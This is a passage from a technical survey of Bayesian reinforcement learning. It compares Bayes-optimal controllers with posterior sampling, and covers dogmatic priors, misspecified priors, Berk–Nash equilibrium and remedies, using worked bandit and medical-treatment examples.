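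2. Because μ is deterministic and true, its posterior probability never falls below its prior probability w(μ). The controller therefore expects a return of at least w(μ)/2 from staying. If w(μ) is 0.001, that is 0.0005.
3. Eventually the expected return from leaving is below this figure, and a Bayes-optimal controller would stay. So it makes no excursions after some time t₀.
4. Another computable environment matches μ until t₀ and then pays 1 per step for leaving. The controller sees the same data in both, so it stays and earns 1/2 per step when it could earn 1.

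Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The controller stops searching because its current strategy yields enough reward that it expects to lose more by searching further than it would gain. The second environment had positive prior probability from the start, as the theorem on posterior sampling in general environments requires. A posterior-sampling controller would keep drawing models in which leaving yields more reward, so it would keep checking whether it does.

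### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to construct a prior that keeps a Bayes-optimal controller following almost any chosen policy. Their result concerns AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which is the Bayes-optimal controller for a prior over all computable environments.

Let ξ be the mixture for any such prior, let π be any computable policy, however bad, and let ε be a small positive number. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the controller follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. A new prior gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the original mixture the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

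While the controller follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. With rewards between 0 and 1 and normalised returns, deviating is worth at most

ε/(1 + ε) < ε,

because ν pays nothing afterwards. Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts for it. As long as that is more than ε, the only Bayes-optimal action is the one π prescribes. For ε = 0.1, the controller obeys any policy with a predicted return above 0.1, since it expects at most 0.091 from disobeying.

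In a bandit, a prior of this kind can make the controller keep pulling any arm that sometimes gives a reward. If the task is to predict bits and π gets only every third bit right, the controller's average reward is 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. If the controller has a fixed finite lifetime, then for every deterministic policy there is a prior under which it is the only optimal policy.

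The dogmatic prior supports good prediction almost as well as the original prior. With ε = 0.1, each environment keeps at least 1/11 of its original weight, so the bound on total prediction error rises by at most ln 11, or 2.4 nats. The controller accurately predicts the results of the actions it takes. Its errors are about actions it never takes, which do not enter the KL divergence under its policy.

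Such priors are also difficult to exclude by requiring simplicity. Universal priors weight environments by the length of the programs that produce them, and this length depends on the programming language. Requiring a short program to translate between the chosen language and a reference language does not exclude the dogmatic prior if π is simple, because the language behind that prior then meets the requirement. Leike and Hutter note that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the reference language.

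A sampling controller with the same prior is more likely to deviate from π. For ε = 0.1, it draws one of the original environments about once in 11 draws, then acts optimally for that environment, even if this means deviating from π. The first deviation refutes ν if the true environment does not punish it, but leads the controller into a trap if it does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why AIXI may not converge to optimal behaviour, and names Thompson sampling as a remedy.

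A longer horizon alone does not help here, because the threatened punishment is permanent and the controller would lose more reward over a longer horizon. The Bayes-optimal controller is strongly asymptotically optimal if the prior contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which no choice is irreversible, and the effective horizon grows without limit. Under those conditions, the reward lost by experimenting eventually becomes small compared with the reward available over the future in which the result is useful.

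### When sampling wastes its pulls

Some problems reverse the comparison. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with n + 1 arms and n equally likely models. Arm 1 pays 1 − ε under every model. In each model, a different one of the other arms pays 1 and the rest pay 0.

With 100 models, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal controller pulls arm 1 forever and gets a discounted return of 9.9 out of a possible 10. Posterior sampling never pulls arm 1, because arm 1 is not the best arm in any model. It tries the other arms one by one, with no reward until it finds the right one, which takes about n/2 failed pulls on average (49.5 here). Its expected discounted return is 1.0.

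Posterior sampling converges to the best arm, which the Bayes-optimal controller never finds. Finding it increases reward by 0.01 per step, so without discounting it takes 4,950 steps to recover the reward lost during the search.

Posterior sampling skipped the one-period test in the irreversible problem for the same reason. It never chooses an action that is second best under every model, even if that action is best for someone who does not know which model is true.

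### Is convergence a requirement of rationality?

The failures of the Bayes-optimal controller have led some theorists to doubt whether it deserves the name "optimal". One can put their argument in four steps:

1. The prior gives the true model positive probability.
2. With unlimited time, the controller could find out which action is best.
3. A rational controller that could find this out will not act suboptimally forever.
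4. The Bayes-optimal controller sometimes does.

Bayes optimality is therefore not sufficient for rationality. In the two-arm example, steps 1, 2 and 4 are facts about the problem, so the dispute is about step 3.

To a subjective Bayesian, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected value under its beliefs and preferences, and information is worth only what it adds to expected reward. At p = 0.05, trying the risky arm has an expected return of 4.775, compared with 5 for the safe arm. A subjective Bayesian would therefore reject a requirement to test the risky arm, because the test lowers expected return by 0.225 for information that will probably be useless. This calculation already includes the chance that the risky arm is better, so choosing the safe arm can be rational even if the controller never learns whether it is.

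The case for never testing the risky arm is strongest when the prior is known. If a manufacturer builds thousands of machines and 5 percent of them have a good risky arm, never testing it gives a higher total discounted return than posterior sampling. The loss falls entirely on that 5 percent, but the manufacturer cannot tell in advance which machines those are.

One reply is that convergence may require giving up almost no reward. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that there is always a nearly optimal policy that learns every identified parameter. In the two-arm example, a controller can wait 50 steps before it tries the risky arm. It still learns the truth, and the expected loss from the test, discounted to the start, is only 0.225 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.001.

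That result helps both sides. If learning sacrifices so little discounted reward, a small preference for knowing the truth would justify it. But other nearly optimal policies behave quite differently in the long run, so long-run behaviour is a poor guide to how good a policy is by the discounted standard. At step 50, the test again lowers discounted reward by 0.225, measured from that step. Unless it has bound itself in advance, a controller that maximises discounted reward will postpone the test again. Someone who finds this absurd may really be objecting to the discount factor. The Bayesian can answer that if the distant future matters, the controller should discount less, and it will then explore more.

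Those who distrust their prior have a different objection. A figure like 0.05 is often little more than a guess, and the Bayes-optimal controller in this example never collects an observation that could correct it. Suppose the risky arm is in fact good in a fraction f of such problems, while both controllers use p = 0.05. The expected discounted losses are then

5f for the Bayes-optimal controller and 0.17 + 3.10f for posterior sampling.

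If f is 0.5, they are 2.5 and 1.72. If f is 0.01, they are 0.05 and 0.20. Sampling protects against having been too pessimistic, since it does better exactly when f is above 1/11, where the test is worthwhile.

A Bayesian can answer that such doubts belong in the prior. An agent who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5 should use p = 0.275, and will then test the risky arm at once. This answer works when the agent can identify its doubts and assign them probabilities, but it is less convincing for a large set of models, where nobody can review every consequence of the prior weights. The dogmatic prior shows how much damage an unnoticed feature of a prior can do.

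Leike goes further and concludes that Bayes optimality is too subjective to be a standard for general environments, since nearly any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Pareto optimality also fails as a standard, because every policy satisfies it. It requires only that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and for any two policies, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second when their actions first differ. Of the criteria Leike considers, only asymptotic optimality is achievable, nontrivial and independent of the prior.

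But a criterion can be independent of the prior without being a requirement of rationality. Asymptotic optimality does not limit losses over any finite period, and it can require dangerous experiments. Leike and Hutter themselves doubt that its weak version is a good standard. Step 3 therefore looks too strong as a general principle. It is more plausible for an agent that has a long future, can recover from its mistakes and has little reason to trust its prior.

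Even for such an agent, posterior sampling gives limited protection, because the same prior determines how often it explores. If p is one in a million, it takes a million steps on average to first try the risky arm. If that arm is good, posterior sampling eventually converges, but so late that its expected discounted loss at γ = 0.9 is almost the full 5.

Leike and colleagues point out that the two approaches can be combined if the mixture is itself one of the models, by giving it a prior probability close to 1. A sampling controller then follows the Bayes-optimal policy on most draws and tests some other model on the rest. In the two-arm example with p = 0.05, suppose the mixture has a probability of 0.99 and the original models share the remaining 0.01 in the same proportions as before. The controller pulls the risky arm with probability 0.0005 per step until it learns which original model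 is true, which takes 2,000 steps on average. Its expected discounted loss is 0.251, just above the minimum of 0.25.

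## When the prior is wrong

A doctor's prior can be wrong in several ways. It may put the share of hospitals where treatment A is better at half when the real share is 70 percent, which reduces reward somewhat early on. It may give the true success rates a probability of one in a million, which can delay learning for a very long time. Or it may exclude the true rates, in which case posterior sampling may settle on the wrong treatment or never settle on one.

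### A slightly wrong distribution of models

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study tasks of H steps in which the true model comes from one prior and the controller uses another. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of models. If the mean rewards of two actions never differ by more than 1, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward of posterior sampling by at most

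2H²ε.

For ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 over 10 steps and 20 over 100 steps. From 500 steps on, it exceeds the largest possible loss.

The proof compares the histories that the two priors lead to. Similar priors can give very different posteriors after some histories, but those histories are rare. Averaged over histories, the distance between the posteriors is at most 2ε, so at each step the two controllers choose different actions with probability at most 2ε. Over H steps, their histories differ with probability at most 2Hε, and a difference reduces total reward by at most H.

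Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2 when there are many more actions than steps and ε is far below 1/H, so no general bound on the loss can grow more slowly than H². A controller that bases each choice on n posterior draws can be n times as sensitive to errors in the prior.

The bound can be very loose for a particular problem. Replacing a continuous prior with a fine grid of models gives ε = 1, though the controller may behave in almost the same way. A wrong prior can even help. In the earlier example with one patient left, a sampling doctor who was wrongly certain of θ₁ would make the Bayes-optimal choice every time.

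### Too little probability on the true model

A long horizon lets the controller correct its prior only if it collects the right data. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe arms that succeed half the time and risky arms that may succeed three quarters of the time. The controller's prior gives each risky arm a probability of 1/T² of being good, where T is the number of steps. For T = 1,000, the controller has a probability of about 0.001 of ever trying a given risky arm. If that arm is in fact good, the controller loses a quarter of a success per step in almost every run.

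The paper concludes that a wrong prior can have effects that do not diminish with T. But in this example, the prior gets worse as T grows. If the prior probability were positive and did not change with T, the controller would eventually try the arm.

In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) work out the worst-case regret for two actions and two models. If the true model has a small prior probability p, this regret is of order √(T/p), so reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes that order ten times as large. If p is close to 1, the order is √((1 − p)T), which shrinks as the prior puts more weight on the true model.

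The hard problem resembles the doctor's problem. One arm succeeds half the time under both models. The other, uncertain arm succeeds with probability 1/2 + Δ under the true model and 1/2 − Δ under the false one, where Δ = 1/√(8pT). Each pull of the uncertain arm yields about 8Δ² = 1/(pT) nats of evidence. At first the controller pulls it with probability p, so it makes about pT pulls in T steps and collects about one nat. Its beliefs hardly change, and it loses Δ at nearly every step. For p = 0.01 and a million steps, Δ is 0.0035 and the total loss is roughly 3,500.

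Because Δ shrinks as T grows, the hardest problem is different for each horizon. In a fixed problem of this kind, regret eventually grows more slowly than √T. Liu and Li conclude that posterior sampling can explore too little, and suggest adding exploration techniques from other bandit algorithms. They leave open whether the modified algorithm would still benefit fully from a good prior.

### Full support with a poor rate

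A prior can have positive density everywhere and still lead to high regret. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, study arms with normal rewards whose mean and variance σ² are both unknown. Their priors have density proportional to

(σ²)^(−1−α).

Setting α = −1 gives a uniform prior on the variance. Setting α = 0 gives the reference prior, and α = 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior. Both are standard choices for a prior meant to contain little information.

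For every α below 0, posterior sampling achieves the best possible logarithmic regret. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best one costs about

Δ · ln T / (½ · ln(1 + Δ²/σ²)),

which is about 40 after a million steps for Δ = σ = 1. The reference prior misses this optimum in some problems, and with the Jeffreys prior regret can grow as a power of T.

The trouble starts when the best arm's first few rewards are low and close together. The posterior then favors a tiny variance and puts almost all its probability on a low mean. Suppose the best arm has mean 0 and variance 1, and the other arm has a known mean of −1. If the best arm's first two rewards are −1.50 and −1.52, a controller using the Jeffreys prior has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a mean above −1 at each step. It therefore takes about 10,000 steps to try the best arm again.

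Let S be the sum of squared deviations of the early rewards from their average. The probability density of a small S times the wait it causes is proportional to S^(−1−α), which has a finite integral near zero only if α is negative. If waits are cut off at T steps, the expected wait grows as ln T for α = 0 and as a power of T for positive α.

All these priors have a smooth, positive density near the true mean and variance, so they meet the KL support condition. They differ in how much weight they give to tiny variances. Honda and Takemura therefore recommend a more conservative prior that favours large variances, so that posterior sampling returns more often to arms that look bad. They also point out that the high expected regret comes from rare runs, so the standard priors may perform well in most runs.

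### The closest wrong model

If the prior excludes the truth, no amount of data can lead to the true model. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that, for independent data, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) extended this to models with infinitely many parameters and gave rates of convergence. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin's *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) used examples to show that this concentration requires assumptions beyond prior mass near the closest model.

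If several models are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior puts half its weight on a heads probability of 0.4 and half on 0.6. The posterior odds of 0.6 against 0.4 are then 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses this difference is typically around 100 either way, so the posterior puts almost all its weight on one false model. Later it will put almost all its weight on the other, and it will keep switching between them forever.

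In the inventory problem of Milz and colleagues, where the controller cannot influence the data, the posterior also concentrates on a fixed set of closest models when the prior excludes the true model. But their proof that the computed cost converges to the true optimum requires the prior to include the true model. The closest model gives the best predictions, but those predictions may not lead to the best actions.

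### When the closest model depends on the policy

Once actions affect the data, the closest model can change with the policy. Suppose the doctor now considers only two models. The A model gives success rates of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the B model reverses them. A success with A or a failure with B multiplies the odds of the A model by 1.5. The other two outcomes divide them by 1.5. If the true success rates are a and b, the mean evidence for the A model is

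ln 1.5 · (2a − 1) per use of A, and ln 1.5 · (1 − 2b) per use of B.

| True rates of A and B | Evidence for the A model per use of A | Evidence for the A model per use of B | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | +0.16 | +0.16 | Settles on A |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | +0.16 | −0.24 | Settles on A or B, depending on early results |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | −0.16 | +0.24 | Never settles |

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) prove in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* that these three patterns are the only ones possible when two models recommend different actions and neither action's evidence averages to zero. They call the patterns uniform dominance, self-confirming and self-defeating.

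With true success rates of 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, both treatments work better than the doctor expects. Whichever one the doctor gives does well, which supports the model in which that treatment is better. Starting from even odds, the sampling doctor settles on A with a probability of about 31 percent, and from then on averages 0.1 fewer successes per patient than B would give. Unlike the Bayes-optimal controllers that stop learning too early, this doctor keeps collecting evidence, but the evidence keeps favouring the wrong model.

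With true rates of 0.3 and 0.2, each treatment disappoints the model that recommends it. In the long run the evidence has to balance, so the doctor gives A to 60 percent of patients:

0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × 0.24 ≈ 0.

The regret is 0.04 successes per patient. The probability of the A model is above 0.8 about 17 percent of the time and below 0.2 about 2 percent of the time, no matter how many patients the doctor has treated.

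Uniform dominance can also be harmful. Dai and colleagues list zero average regret for it, but their table covers only the case where the favoured model recommends the better treatment. Suppose one model predicts success rates of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the other predicts 0.2 and 0.3, and the true rates are 0.5 and 0.6. The first model is closer to the true rate for both treatments, so the doctor settles on A even though B is better.

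### Berk–Nash equilibrium

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) introduced an equilibrium concept that economists use to describe where such a process can settle. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the policy is optimal given the belief, and the belief gives positive probability only to models that minimise the KL divergence under that policy. This is the policy-dependent divergence from earlier sections, except that its minimum may now be above zero. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under mild conditions, every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has such an equilibrium. If the behaviour of agents who maximise expected payoff converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

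In one example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. True mean demand is 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that demand is a − b · price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true points has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside these limits.

If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line has a = 40 and b = 3. This line predicts demand of 10 and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the monopolist wants to switch. If the monopolist always charges 10, every best-fitting line makes a price of 2 look better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36. The belief that supports this equilibrium, a = 40 and b = 10/3, predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price.

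The doctor's self-confirming problem has two equilibria in which the doctor always gives the same treatment. Posterior sampling ends up at one of them, depending on early luck. In the self-defeating problem, the equilibrium is to give A with probability 0.6 while holding even odds on the two models. A doctor who uses posterior sampling also gives A 60% of the time, but the doctor's odds on the models keep changing. Dai and colleagues therefore describe the long run by a distribution over beliefs rather than by an equilibrium.

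They apply this to a seller who considers two levels of demand and assumes the wrong price sensitivity. If the seller underestimates it, sales at the high price can fall short of both models' predictions. This supports the low-demand model, which recommends the low price. Sales then exceed both predictions, and the seller raises the price again. A seller who overestimates price sensitivity cannot enter this cycle, but may settle permanently on the wrong price.

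With more models, the posterior probability of some falls to zero. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025) shows that the posterior concentrates exponentially fast on a "pseudo-truth set". This set excludes models that fit worse than some member of the set whatever the controller does. The posterior may keep moving among the models in the set. In Dai's simulations, a controller that fitted a quadratic reward curve to a differently shaped one had no single limiting estimate, and its average regret did not fall to zero. Dai and colleagues argue that permanent fluctuation among all the models becomes less likely as their number grows, so the posterior usually concentrates on one or a few of them.

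### A projection of the truth

Learning systems that estimate values directly face the same problem when their functions are too simple. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, put a posterior on the Bellman operator, the map from a guess at the value of each state and action to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If the true operator is outside the model class, the posterior concentrates on the closest one inside it. With normally distributed errors, the closest operator is the one that minimises the mean squared error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action.

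Suppose a model has to give the same value to two states whose correct values are 0 and 10. The projection is the average of the correct values, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. It is 9 if the policy visits the second state 90 percent of the time, and 5 if it visits both equally often. More data bring the estimate closer to this weighted average, not to the correct values.

The theorem assumes a fixed distribution of visits and a unique closest operator. If the controller changes its policy in response to the estimate, the projection changes too, and the same feedback as in the doctor's problem can occur. Fellows and colleagues tested a sampling method based on their theory on two control tasks with rare rewards. The method solved both tasks in all five runs, while a standard method, soft actor-critic, consistently failed. These results support the claim that the method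 explores well, but they do not measure how much worse it performs when the prior excludes the truth.

### Remedies

A controller that faces many similar tasks can estimate the prior from earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues analyse this approach, known as meta-learning. For independent arms with random success rates, the number of tasks required grows as 1/ε². The controller must pull an arm at least twice in a task, because one result per task does not show how much the arm's success rate varies between tasks. The bound on the loss is proportional to H²ε, so doubling H without raising the bound takes 16 times as many tasks.

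In an experiment with six correlated arms and ten steps per task, learning the average rewards soon gave better results than keeping a wrong prior fixed. Learning the correlations as well improved the results further, but could take many tasks. The published curves use the best exploration length at each point, which would not be known in advance in practice.

Added exploration helps most when the prior includes the truth but gives it too little probability. If a single pull reveals whether a risky arm is good, an agent that pulls it with probability 1/100 at each step will find out after 100 steps on average, however small the prior probability that the arm is good.

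It helps much less when the prior excludes the true model. In the self-confirming problem, a doctor who is nearly sure of the A model would have to give B to more than 40 percent of patients before the combined evidence counted against that model.

Another option is to temper the posterior by raising each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, so that beliefs change more slowly. In the doctor's problem, this scales all the evidence by the same factor and cannot change its sign, so the self-defeating doctor still gives A to 60 percent of patients. In the self-confirming problem, a power of 1/2 reduces the chance of settling on A from 31 to about 25 percent, and a power of 1/10 reduces it to about 8 percent. But this depends on the starting probabilities. If the A model started with a probability of 0.7, strong tempering would make the wrong choice almost certain, because a lucky run of results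 would be less likely to overcome the prior.

A more direct repair is to add a flexible model. Suppose the doctor gives a prior probability of 1 percent to a model in which each treatment has its own unknown success rate, with a uniform prior. If A really succeeds 70 percent of the time, each use of it provides about 0.022 nats of evidence against the A model's rate of 60 percent. After about 300 uses of A, the flexible model is as probable as the A model. The doctor then draws success rates from the flexible model more and more often, tries B again and eventually finds that it is better.

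The flexible model still assumes that success rates stay constant, so it can also be wrong. In larger problems, a model that leaves every transition probability free may need a lot of data before it predicts better than a simple but wrong one.
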